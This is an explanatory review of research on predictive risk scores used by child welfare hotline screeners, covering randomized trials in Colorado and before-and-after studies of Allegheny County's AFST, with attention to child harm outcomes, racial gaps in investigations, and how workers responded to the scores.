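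Barmomanesh found it hard to balance accuracy and fairness, a less encouraging conclusion than the one from other public services. The difficulty varied with the input records, the type of model and how well it worked for each ethnic group. The thesis lists the trade-off between balanced error rates and calibration, which the theorems predict, among its limitations. The two results are compatible, because a correction can leave a model's flags about as accurate as before while making the same score correspond to different levels of risk in different groups.

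Barmomanesh also points out that researchers have examined the fairness of child welfare models far less than that of models for criminal reoffending and university admissions, partly because there are few child welfare tools to examine. According to the ACLU, agencies in at least 11 American states were using predictive tools in child welfare by 2021. Some of these agencies could not audit their own tool without outside help. When Ho and Burke asked Larimer County, Colorado, which variables its tool used to assess families, a spokeswoman replied that the variables were part of the code that the Auckland developers had written and that the county did not have "this level of detail".

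## Randomized trials of access to the score

A randomized trial can test whether children are better off when hotline staff see their risk scores, which an audit can't. Researchers randomly choose which families' scores staff see, then compare what happens to the children. Because the choice is random, any other differences between the two groups should be due to chance. Economists have run two such trials at American hotlines, both in Colorado. In one, children whose scores staff could see had fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the share of families investigated did not change. In the other, in Douglas County, staff decisions changed slightly, and the researchers could not detect effects on children.

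### A trial in a large Colorado county

*Better Together*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes the first trial. It ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties, where 92 percent of residents are white. A team discusses each non-emergency referral on the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each day, each with about six workers and at least one supervisor. One member looks up information while another types notes, and the team talks until everyone agrees. The teams screen in about 30 percent of referrals.

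Teams used the tool at one point in this routine, when a worker typed in the referral number after someone had read the caller's account aloud. For about half of the families, the screen showed a score for each child, with the household's highest score displayed most prominently. For the others, it showed no score. If the call about the two hungry siblings had come to this county, the team would have seen scores of 16 and 12 if the family was in the first group, and the same files without scores if it was in the second.

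The score came from a LASSO model trained on about 500,000 records from across the state to predict removal within two years, with an AUC of 0.76. The model left out race, ethnicity, disability and the current call, so the allegation itself could not affect the score. Workers could already look up nearly all the information it used. They did not have to use the score, and managers did not check whether they did. Their training covered cases the score should not decide, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse of a child with no history, which state law requires the county to investigate.

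The trial randomly assigned each family to a group when it first appeared in the trial, and the family stayed in that group if it was reported again. This matters because the average child in the trial had more than two referrals. The final sample has 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams recorded the score in 73 percent of the cases where it was available, and they may have looked at it in others. Grimon and Mills compare all the children whose scores were available with all those whose scores were not, whether or not the team looked. Comparing only the cases where teams looked could mislead, because teams might look more often when a case worries them.

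In the first months of the trial, the organisation running the tool accidentally overwrote some families' random assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. When a family's makeup changed and brought together children from both groups, the repaired system gave them all scores, which moved 80 children into the group with scores. It also assigned siblings with no mother on record by separate coin tosses, so three such siblings had only a one in eight chance of staying in the group without scores. The researchers adjust for this, and the two groups look alike on everything recorded before the trial. If they assume the least favourable outcomes for the children who switched, the main effect shrinks by about a fifth and is no longer statistically significant.

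### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. They combined six counts into a harm index: high-priority visits, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, diagnoses of maltreatment, and injuries inflicted on purpose. They started counting 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The table gives the results from the February 2026 version of the paper. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the score had no effect.

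| Outcome | Without scores | Effect of access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 by definition | Down 0.050 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injury, per child | About 0.16 | Down 0.034 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Any hospital visit | 41.2% | Down 0.5 points | Not significant |
| Referred again | 61.2% | Down 1.8 points | Not significant |
| Removed from home | 3.5% | Up 0.3 points | Not significant |

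A fall of 0.05 standard deviations is about a tenth of the gap in the index between children who entered foster care and those who did not. It is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of 0.1 to almost no change. The equivalent interval for injuries includes a small increase. The trial provides very little evidence about removals, since its results are compatible with anything from a third fewer to 50 percent more.

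The estimated fall in injuries has shrunk from 32 percent in an abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) to 29 percent in the January 2025 version of the paper and 21 percent in the 2026 version. The 2025 version counted hospital visits only for the 3,431 children referred during the first year, because the researchers wanted enough time for visits to occur and worried that staff could see every family's score once the trial ended. They had not planned this restriction when they registered the trial. The 2026 version uses all 4,681 children, including those referred later, who had less time to show any benefit. The three estimates are well within each other's margins of error, but 21 percent is the best of them because it doesn't depend on a sample chosen after the trial was registered.

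Much of the fall in the index comes from a few children who went to hospital repeatedly. In the 2025 version, 1.6 percent of the children without scores were in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with about 0.5 percent of the children with scores. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 27 children against 9. The median child in this extreme group had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. In the 2026 version, the reduction in extreme cases is again about two thirds. But when the index included only whether a child had any visit of each kind, not how many, it fell by 0.038, which was not significant. So the evidence that the score protected a small number of badly harmed children is stronger than the evidence that it helped most children a little.

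It seems unlikely that families whose scores the teams saw simply stayed away from hospitals, perhaps for fear of another report, since their total visits and lower-priority visits hardly changed. A placebo test with cancer visits also found no difference, but it adds little because such visits are so rare that the trial could have detected only a very large change.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool saved more than it cost. It cost about $280,000 over two years, and they count about 20 fewer victims of maltreatment, each of whom would have cost public services at least $62,500. Their estimate treats every child kept out of the extreme group as a victim who would otherwise have gone unprotected, although many had probably already been maltreated. But even a quarter of the estimated $1.25 million in savings would still cover the tool's cost.

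### Fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children

The trial included 170 Black children, about 4 percent of the sample. The researchers' estimates imply the following investigation rates for children in the lower and upper halves of the risk scores.

| Group | Investigated, team without score | Investigated, team with score |
|---|---|---|
| Black, lower half | 69% | 32% |
| Other children, lower half | 27% | 30% |
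| Black, upper half | 43% | 41% |
| Other children, upper half | 32% | 31% |

When teams could see a low score, they investigated Black children about as often as other children with low scores, a statistically significant change (p = 0.03). Grimon and Mills suggest that workers had partly judged Black children by their beliefs about Black families in general, and that a low score gave them the confidence to close the referral.

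But some of these groups have as few as 23 children, which may be only about ten families, since the average referral lists more than two children. The 69 percent is also odd, because it means teams without scores investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than high-scoring Black children, which neither prejudice nor real danger would easily explain. Chance probably exaggerated the original gap, and therefore the improvement.

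The result is weaker under other calculations. The researchers had registered a plan to use the full 1-to-20 scale instead of dividing it into two halves, and the change is not significant in that analysis. It is also not significant if they add race data from hospital records to the agency's files, which lacked race for 29 percent of the children. Across all scores, investigations of Black children fell by 13 points relative to those of other children, but the margin of error is about 21 points either way.

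The effects on gaps in harm are even less certain. Among families whose scores the teams couldn't see, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food assistance each had a higher average harm index than children outside their group. Access to the score narrowed these gaps by an estimated 55 to 82 percent, but none of the four changes is statistically significant. For Black children, the estimated gap fell from 0.38 to 0.15, but the data are also compatible with the gap widening substantially.

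### How a score could help when teams don't follow it

Teams with access to the score did not investigate more high-scoring families, so that does not explain the fall in injuries. Investigation rates barely rose with the score in either group, and access to the score made no clear difference to that pattern. The 2024 abstract reported that teams with the tool shifted toward low-scoring children, but that result came from including 544 children whose referrals went to an overflow meeting where nobody used the tool.

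Yet teams that saw the scores seem to have chosen different children to investigate. In the 2025 version, children whose referrals were closed by teams with scores went on to have a harm index 0.074 standard deviations lower than those whose referrals were closed by teams without them. Because randomization had made the two groups similarly endangered at the start, this suggests that teams with scores were better at identifying safe children, though the difference could be due to chance (p is between 0.05 and 0.1). Investigators, who did not get the scores, found injuries on 11 percent of the children sent by teams with scores, compared with 6 percent of those sent by teams without them. Among high-scoring children, those whom teams with scores chose for investigation had been to hospital more often in the previous six months, although the teams could not see medical records. The children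 these teams chose also had a higher predicted harm index overall.

Grimon and Mills think the score improved decisions by changing what teams paid attention to. The score summed up a family's history, so workers could spend less effort assembling it and more on things the score left out, such as what the caller was describing now. For the two siblings, a team that saw a 16 would know that the family's past was worrying and could concentrate on whether the children had eaten that day and who was looking after them.

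The evidence for this comes from the notes that teams typed during their discussions. Two groups of words became more common when a score was available:

- Words about siblings or custody appeared in 59 percent of notes without a score and 63 percent with one.
- Words about time or urgency appeared in 65 percent without a score and 69 percent with one.

The increases are small, and the one for siblings and custody is not significant at the 5 percent level. The words also fit the explanation imperfectly, because the list for time includes "new", "current" and "emergency" but also "history", "prior" and "past", which describe what the score already covers. Teams may have mentioned siblings more often just because the screen listed a score for each child. The 2025 version also reports that the benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals and in those where workers had expressed uncertainty.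 That fits the explanation better, since a summary of the files should help most when the files are confusing.

The explanation also depends on investigations protecting children, since investigating an endangered child instead of a safer one lowers total harm only if the investigation helps. Removals did not rise, so any benefit would have to come from services, monitoring or changes in parents' behaviour. Suppose that, for one in ten referred children, seeing the score led teams to investigate when they otherwise would not have, and that teams closed the same number of other referrals instead. To lower the average index by 0.05, each swap would have to reduce harm by 0.5 standard deviations, which is the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. This is possible, because a child who goes to hospital repeatedly can have an index many standard deviations above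 the average, and preventing a few such cases would be enough. But the size of the benefit required is a reason to expect a smaller effect in a second trial.

### Teams with the score against the algorithm alone

A county might do better by following a useful score, but the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others whatever the score. Grimon and Mills used the children whose scores the teams could not see to estimate what would have happened under a rule of investigating the 30 percent with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated.

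Where the teams and the rule agree, the outcome is already on record. Where they disagree, the researchers have to make assumptions:

- The team investigated a child and the rule would not. The researchers assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- The team closed the referral and the rule would have investigated. They subtract an assumed benefit from the child's harm index, but never let it fall below the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. They then try a range of assumed benefits.

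Both choices favor the algorithm, so its estimated result can't be worse than that of teams without scores. The useful comparison is with the teams that had scores. Those teams did better than the algorithm if an investigation lowers harm by less than about one standard deviation, and about equally well if it lowers harm by more. The difference is not statistically significant for any realistic effect of an investigation.

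A rough calculation shows why the rule needs such large benefits. If the teams' choices were unrelated to the score, the rule would newly investigate about 21 percent of all children (30 percent of the 70 percent whom the teams left alone). To match the teams' gain of 0.05, those investigations would have to lower harm by about 0.24 on average. Many of these children never went to hospital, so their index can't fall, and the others would have to benefit much more.

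The assumptions are fairly favorable to the algorithm, but they could be more so. If some needless investigations harm children, a rule that avoided them would do better than estimated. The calculation also treats every investigation as equally beneficial, although a worker who hears the caller's account might be able to tell which families a visit would help. The rule ranks families on their history and ignores the call. A model that used the allegation, or one trained on hospital records, might do better. Grimon and Mills accept that an algorithm with richer data could in principle outperform their teams. Their calculation is good evidence against letting this score make the decision, but weak evidence about algorithms in general.

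They also used the same imagined rule to study fairness, and found that it would have led to investigations of Hispanic and low-income children considerably more often, relative to other children, than the teams' own decisions did. This finding needs few assumptions because it only requires sorting families by score. Whether the extra investigations would be unfair is harder to settle. Hospital records also showed more harm to Hispanic and low-income children when teams had no score, so the extra investigations might have reflected real danger. The researchers respond that these investigations would not have reduced harm in these groups more than the teams with scores did, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the benefits they assumed.

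A milder change would be to require investigations only for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and whose referrals the teams closed, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 above average when they had. Teams that see the score already seem to find most of the high-scoring children who need a visit, so requiring them to investigate the rest would add many visits and prevent little harm. The difference between the two groups is based on a small number of children and is not quite significant (p = 0.07).

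### Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the other trial in Douglas County, a wealthy Denver suburb. They studied whether the score affected decisions to investigate, how long decisions took, later referrals and foster care. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) describe the setting in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Teams discussed each referral, and the trial randomly selected which teams could see the score. The score used 460 inputs from child protection and public benefits records, but no criminal records or information from the current call.

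Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families and no less likely to close low-risk referrals, perhaps because they feared missing an endangered child more than troubling a safe family. The score also slightly shortened discussions. In the other county, it saved an estimated one minute or so out of twenty, which could easily be chance. So neither trial gives an agency much reason to buy a score to save time.

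The timing of the score may explain why it had so little effect in Douglas County. Workers there opened it after their first discussion, when they had usually reached a view, whereas teams in the larger county saw it before they began to deliberate. Seeing the score late can lead a team to reconsider its decision, but it can hardly change which questions the team asks along the way. Eiermann and colleagues found only two changed decisions in transcripts of 207 discussions. No trial has varied when staff see the score, though this would be inexpensive to test.

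The Douglas County trial was poorly suited to measuring effects on children. It assigned teams to see scores day by day instead of assigning each family to one group, so a family could come before a team without the score on Monday and a team with it a month later. If its children later did well, nobody could tell which decision had helped. In the larger county, 42 percent of the children had another referral during the trial. If Douglas County families came back as often and half of those referrals went to teams with scores, about a fifth of the comparison children would have had a later referral reviewed by a team with the score.

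COVID-19 made the problem worse by moving meetings online and reducing reports to hotlines. In the larger county, reports had recovered to only about 80 percent of normal when its trial began. Serious outcomes such as removal are rare, so a trial needs thousands of children to detect even a large change in them. The lack of measurable effects on children in Douglas County therefore isn't evidence that the score had no effect, and it doesn't contradict the other trial.

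### Agencies that work differently

Teams in the larger Colorado county treated the score as one more piece of information, whereas Allegheny County's high-risk protocol makes "screen in" the default. Such a rule could catch children whom workers would overlook or stop workers from weighing what the caller said. The Colorado estimates suggest that mandatory investigations would add little, but they come from teams who were free to ignore the score. Studies of Allegheny's default, including one in the American Economic Association's programme, compare referrals that were not randomized.

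Agencies also differ in who makes the decision and in what information the model uses. Six people discussing a family may notice more than a single screener, and the larger Colorado teams seem to have treated children from disadvantaged groups more equally when they had the score, although team size was not randomly assigned. Allegheny's second version of the AFST uses the type of allegation, which the Colorado score left for workers to judge. If the benefit comes from this division of labour between score and worker, as Grimon and Mills propose, then giving a model more information could make it more accurate but less useful.

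If their explanation is right and the score works mainly by drawing attention to the children and the current allegation, a short summary of the family's history or a reminder to consider each child separately might do the same. Either would be easier for a parent to understand and challenge than several hundred weights. Both trials compared a score with no score, so they can't show whether the prediction itself was needed.

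The trials also do not show whether a benefit lasts. The Grimon and Mills trial ended after 17 months, and the children who entered in its last months showed no gain, perhaps because their hospital records covered too short a time. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study was not randomized, and one of the researchers helped to develop these tools. They found that the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk families, but the effect faded over time.

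The racial results are the hardest to carry over to other places. About 40 percent of Allegheny's calls concern at least one Black child, and workers who deal with Black families every day may respond to a low score differently from workers who rarely do. The Colorado estimate was a 13-point fall in investigations of Black children relative to other children. A trial would need between 900 and 1,000 Black children to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size, and Allegheny receives referrals about that many in a month or two.

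## Before-and-after studies and natural experiments

Allegheny County introduced the AFST across its whole hotline in August 2016, without a randomized trial. Researchers have compared the county's decisions before and after that date, so anything else that changed at the time can look like an effect of the tool. They have also used natural experiments, in which an accident affects which scores screeners see. In Allegheny, a software fault showed screeners some wrong scores, and in a western county the software could display scores only in the morning.

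These studies give fairly good evidence that Allegheny's screeners treated Black and white families with similar scores more alike after 2016, but much weaker evidence that children were better off.

### The evaluation that the county commissioned

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), a Stanford University study, compared about 31,000 children on GPS referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. It left out the tool's first four months because the county initially produced a score only if it already had a record of a child on the call. Many newborns had no record, even when the county knew a lot about their parents.

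The researchers could not observe harm, so they judged decisions by what happened next. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county then opened a case or linked the child to an existing one, or if it took no action but someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to close a referral as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. These measures are rough because they depend on what investigators and callers do, and a neglected child can easily go two months without another call. Extending the period to six months gave similar results.

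| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Accurate investigations, white children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate closures, all children | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| Share of white children screened in | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| Share of Black children screened in | 53.1% | 50.3% |

The gain behind these averages was larger at first and later shrank. The researchers fitted a straight line to the monthly figures from before the tool, extended it, and compared the later figures with it. The accuracy of investigations had been falling by 0.19 points a month. It jumped by 10.2 points when the tool arrived, then fell by 0.47 points a month. At that pace, its lead over the old trend would have shrunk to about 6 points after 15 months. The jump is statistically clear, but the faster decline could be due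 to chance (p = 0.15).

Almost all of the lasting gain was among white children. After adjusting for differences between families, the researchers estimated that the accuracy of investigations rose by 6.5 points for white children and did not change for Black children. They estimated a total gain of about 24 accurate investigations a month. They also estimated about 11 more inaccurate closures a month, though that increase was not statistically significant.

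Before the tool was introduced, investigations of Black children led to further action more often than investigations of white children. If screeners had simply been too quick to investigate Black families, one would expect the opposite, because more of those investigations should have ended without further action. But investigators decide whether to open a case, and if they were also quicker to act against Black parents, the figures would look the same.

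The evaluation can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of two other changes the county made at the same time. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began making recommendations themselves. The county also lowered the age below which a child required a field screen from seven to four. The old rule would have required a visit to the two hungry siblings, because one of them is five. The accuracy of closures fell most among children aged four to six, which suggests that the loss came from the missing visits and not from the score.

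### The racial gap in investigations

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a much longer period, with 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They called a referral Black if it listed at least one Black child, and white if it listed a white child and no Black child. Their basic calculation was a regression:

chance of investigation = a + b × Black + c × After + d × (Black × After)

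"Black" and "After" each equal 1 or 0. The coefficient b is the gap in investigation rates between Black and white referrals before the tool, c is the change in the rate for white referrals, and d is the change in the gap. The method assumes that, without the tool, the two rates would have moved in parallel. Other things could have changed in 2016, as long as they affected both rates equally.

Before the county adopted the tool, its investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals of Black children than for referrals of white children. The gap then fell by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the calls and in the families' histories. Among referrals with similar allegations, callers, children and scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

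The change was largest among referrals with high scores. The researchers used the third version of the model to score all referrals since 2013, including those made before any screener saw a score. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the county had investigated Black families 9.2 percentage points more often than white families, and that gap fell by 6.0 points. The researchers also estimated that the unwarranted disparity fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 points to between 6.2 and 7.2. They used removal within six months as the sign of danger, while the Michigan study used a new investigation.

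Rittenhouse and colleagues also calculated the racial gap for each of 29 screeners and found that the gaps varied much less after the tool came into use. But they included anyone with at least 20 calls in each period, and with so few calls a screener can have a large gap by chance. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince required at least 350 referrals in each period, which left 11 screeners. They found no significant change in how much the screeners' decisions varied, but warned that their test had little power to detect one.

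### The racial gap in removals

The AFST can affect removals only by changing which families the county investigates, since investigators and judges don't see the score. Before the county adopted the tool, Black referrals were 3.7 percentage points more likely than white ones to lead to a child's removal within three months. After adoption, that gap fell by 1.9 points, or about half.

Investigators or judges might have become more even-handed for other reasons, so Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse referrals, which the county must always investigate, as a control group. If removals had become more equal across the whole system, the racial gap should have narrowed for abuse referrals too.

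The gap fell by 0.1 points among abuse referrals and by 1.7 points more than that among GPS referrals, a difference equal to 48 percent of the earlier gap. The 1.7-point estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to no change. The interval is wide partly because the county had to delete abuse records from before 2015.

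The control group rules out some alternative explanations but not all. A new approach used only for neglect cases, such as more help for families with housing problems, would have narrowed the gap among GPS referrals without affecting abuse cases. The researchers know of no such change at the time.

### What the error table measures

A smaller racial gap isn't necessarily good for children, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted errors before and after the tool.

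| Outcome of GPS referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered foster care within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but the county confirmed no allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

They call the first row a false negative rate and the other two rows false positive rates. Because all six figures fell, they conclude that the tool probably improved decisions for both races.

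But these error rates must be shares of all referrals, whereas a false positive rate is usually counted only among families without a removal. The county investigates every abuse referral, so the usual false positive rate for those would be 100 percent. Rittenhouse and colleagues report 94.2 percent for white children and 89.3 percent for Black children before the tool, which makes sense only if the denominator includes referrals that ended in removal. The GPS figures must also be shares of all referrals. If they were shares of investigations, they would be close to 90 percent, since only about 9 percent of investigated GPS referrals led to a removal within three months.

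The difference matters most for missed removals, which can fall as a share of all referrals either because screeners miss fewer dangerous cases or because the county removes fewer children. The study's regressions imply that, from 2015 on, removals within three months fell by about 1.4 percentage points among Black GPS referrals, or roughly a fifth, and rose by about 0.5 points among white ones.

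Missed removals of Black children fell by 11 percent, less than the fall in all removals of Black children. The share that screeners missed therefore probably did not fall, and it may have risen. For white children, missed removals fell by 22 percent while all removals rose, so screeners caught a larger share. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different follow-up periods, but it agrees with Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who also found a lasting gain in accuracy for white children and none for Black children.

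The drop in needless investigations is also uneven. The county made fewer investigations that ended without a removal among families with low and medium scores, but more among those with high scores, as expected under a rule that makes "screen in" the default. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that an investigation may help a high-scoring family even if the children stay at home, because it can bring services. That is plausible, but they did not test it in this study. Rittenhouse and others are studying separately how investigations affect children near the threshold.

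### Reasons to doubt the result

The model predicts removal, and the researchers also use removal to judge the decisions. If investigators wrongly remove children from some families, the default will send more investigators to similar families, and the removals that follow will appear in the error table as cases that screeners got right. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that some removals are mistakes but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they happen. Even if they are right, the table can't show whether children were safer, and nobody has linked the county's decisions after 2016 to hospital records, as researchers did in the Colorado trial.

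Timing is a separate problem. The yearly gap in investigations dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly rebounded, but the tool arrived in August, so seven months of 2016 came before it. The gap was already unusually small in the second quarter, and the tool seems to have had no effect when that quarter is used as the baseline.

The earlier evaluation also suggests that the narrowing began before the tool. In the trends that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated, the gap shrank from about 13 points in January 2015 to about 5 points in July 2016, because the investigation rate for Black children was falling three times as fast as the rate for white children. After the tool was introduced, both rates levelled off and the gap settled at about 7 points, so the tool may have interrupted a trend towards equality. However, a trend that steep could not have lasted much longer, and fitting straight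 lines to 19 months of noisy data can exaggerate a temporary dip.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the gap showed no consistent trend in the years before the tool. Their better argument is that a general drift would not have been concentrated among high-scoring referrals. The gap among those referrals fell in 2016 and stayed down. The default is the obvious candidate for what changed how screeners handled high-scoring families.

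Two of the study's three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST. They still work with the county on other projects, and they disclose interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. These ties are a reason to compare their figures with those of other teams.

| Study | Period before the tool | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | January 2015 to July 2016 | 7.8 points | 7.1 points |
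| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | January 2015 to July 2016 | 9.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | January 2010 to mid-2016 | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |

The teams all put the gap after the tool was introduced at between 7 and 8 points, but their estimates of the gap before it differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues include five earlier years, and they count referrals where the others count children. The teams also use different rules for excluding records. The estimated improvement therefore ranges from less than 1 point to more than 3, depending mostly on the starting point used.

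### People without the score, and the score without people

Other researchers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about the same tool. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others reported that decisions based on the AFST score alone would have been less equal than those made by the screeners who used it. When the county sent them corrected data in April 2022, Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35,697 children.

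| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced a racial disparity in the algorithm by 10.8 points, while Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the algorithm reduced a racial disparity among workers. Both can be true because the studies use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers using the score with workers who had no score, and Stapleton and colleagues compare workers using the score with what would happen if nobody could overrule it.

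The following example uses invented investigation rates, but it starts from a real difference. The first version's "mandatory screen-in" label applied to about 33 percent of Black children and 21 percent of white children.

| | High scores investigated (Black / white) | Other scores investigated (Black / white) | All investigated (Black / white) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without a score | 65% / 56% | 44% / 36% | 51% / 40% | 11 points |
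| Screeners with a score | 75% / 72% | 36% / 34% | 49% / 42% | 7 points |
| The score alone | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 33% / 21% | 12 points |

Without a score, the screeners in this example treat Black families more harshly than white families with the same risk. Decisions based on the score alone treat families with the same risk identically, but they leave a large overall gap between Black and white families because more Black children have high scores. Screeners who see the score treat families with the same risk more equally, but they still close some high-scoring referrals and open some low-scoring ones. Their overall gap is smaller than the gap from the score alone or from screeners without it.

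The example also shows that a default has two opposite effects on the overall gap. It narrows the gap by making screeners treat high-scoring families of both races more alike, but widens it by sending investigators to more high-scoring families, who are more often Black. If only the rates for high scores changed in the example, the overall gap would stay at about 11 points. The rest of the narrowing has to come from families with lower scores, where no rule requires screeners to justify their decisions. This might explain why the gap in Allegheny stayed smaller among high scores while the overall gap gradually widened again.

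The 17.9-point figure also assumes a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every child in the highest of three risk groups, which included 58 percent of all children. Screeners were investigating fewer than half. If the county had investigated only the children with the "mandatory" label, the gap would have been 11.7 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the AFST was not designed to be used without people. That is a fair point about the county's policy, but the comparison is still a useful warning to an agency that wants its staff to follow a score more closely.

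After the rerun, Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their claim that the tool alone would have been more accurate than the screeners, judged by the outcomes it was built to predict. The tool had originally been ahead by 51.0 percent to 46.5 percent, but with the corrected data the screeners were slightly ahead, by 50.4 percent to 48.4 percent. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way. The corrected data also removed an apparent rise of about 10 points in the share of children investigated. Different ways of cleaning the same county's records can move results this much, so a change of 2 or 3 points in the racial gap deserves some caution.

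### Why screeners narrowed the gap

The team's interviews with screeners suggest a reason for the difference between people and the score. Screeners mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model counts anything in a family's past that is associated with later removal. In one case that GroupLens describes, a worker checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and said that a prison stay ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Old jail records are more common among Black families in the county, so a screener who ignores them will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. Because workers and the model have different aims, Stapleton and colleagues think it is misleading to grade workers on how well they predict removal.

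The interviews explain how workers could have reduced the disparity, but they can't show how much of the reduction came from this kind of reasoning. Before screeners saw any scores, they were already investigating Black children at a rate about 8 percentage points higher than that of white children. They may simply have kept making similar decisions, which happened to be less unequal than the tool's.

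### When the score was wrong

A fault in the first version of the AFST created a natural experiment on how far screeners relied on it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 on which staff were free to decide. After the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model sometimes missed parts of a family's history. Most scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were many points too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been.

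Screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after its launch, but they chose them differently. After the launch, they investigated 71 percent of referrals whose correct score called for a "mandatory screen-in", up from 58 percent. They investigated families with low and moderate scores less often.

Screeners did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66 percent of referrals that showed the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that showed it by mistake. The gap was wider when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals that showed a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Of the families investigated in that range, more than half of those with a higher true score then received services, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

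Screeners probably caught errors because they could still open the files. If a query returned zero past referrals, the worker could look at the data system and see five. These screeners had also spent years making decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired since then, who have always had a score, would catch as many errors.

The evidence is imperfect because some of the mismatch came from records that changed after the call. For example, an investigator may find that the caller named the wrong person as the perpetrator, and correcting the file would change the recalculated score. An investigation can also add information that raises the recalculated score, so some families' original scores might seem too low partly because the county investigated them. The researchers expect such changes to matter much less than the faulty queries, but they could not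 completely separate the two effects.

Wrong labels also affected screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated 57 percent of the families with a mistaken label, compared with their average of 45 percent. Many of these families probably had fairly high true scores, which would account for some of the difference. But a family just below the threshold might have been investigated because of a database error.

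The study found little change in racial gaps. Investigations became slightly less common for Black children and slightly more common for white children. Among referrals that called for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose for both races, a little more for white children. That rate did not vary with the poverty of the family's neighbourhood. This fits what Rittenhouse and colleagues found with more years of data, that the default brought the treatment of high-scoring white families closer to that of high-scoring Black families.

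### Scores without a default

If the default caused much of the change in Allegheny, a score without a default should have less effect. Haim and Vaithianathan provide some evidence from the western county where teams could see scores only in the morning. The county launched its tool in December 2021 and told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information.

Ideally, the study would have compared the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions. The paper describes this design, but according to its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made it impossible to tell morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. The researchers could therefore only compare mornings with afternoons after the launch, and these differed in ways unrelated to the tool. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent. Different kinds of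 callers and allegations also came up at different times of day.

The results are hard to interpret even after adjustment. In the regression with the most controls, teams with the tool investigated families in the "low" and "medium" risk groups about 9 percentage points less often, but these effects are significant only at the 10 percent level. Changes for the other groups were smaller. In a simple comparison, teams that opened the tool investigated 46 percent of children, against 39 percent for teams that did not. Teams choose when to open the tool, so this difference may only reflect which cases worried them.

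Another test in the same paper gives better evidence about defaults. The screen showed each score with a colour and a label, from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers compared families just below and just above each boundary. These families have almost the same risk, so any jump in investigations should come from the colour or the label. There was no jump at most boundaries, but investigations rose where orange changed to red, at the start of the "very high" group. They fell slightly where "very low" changed to "low", which makes little sense as a response to higher risk.

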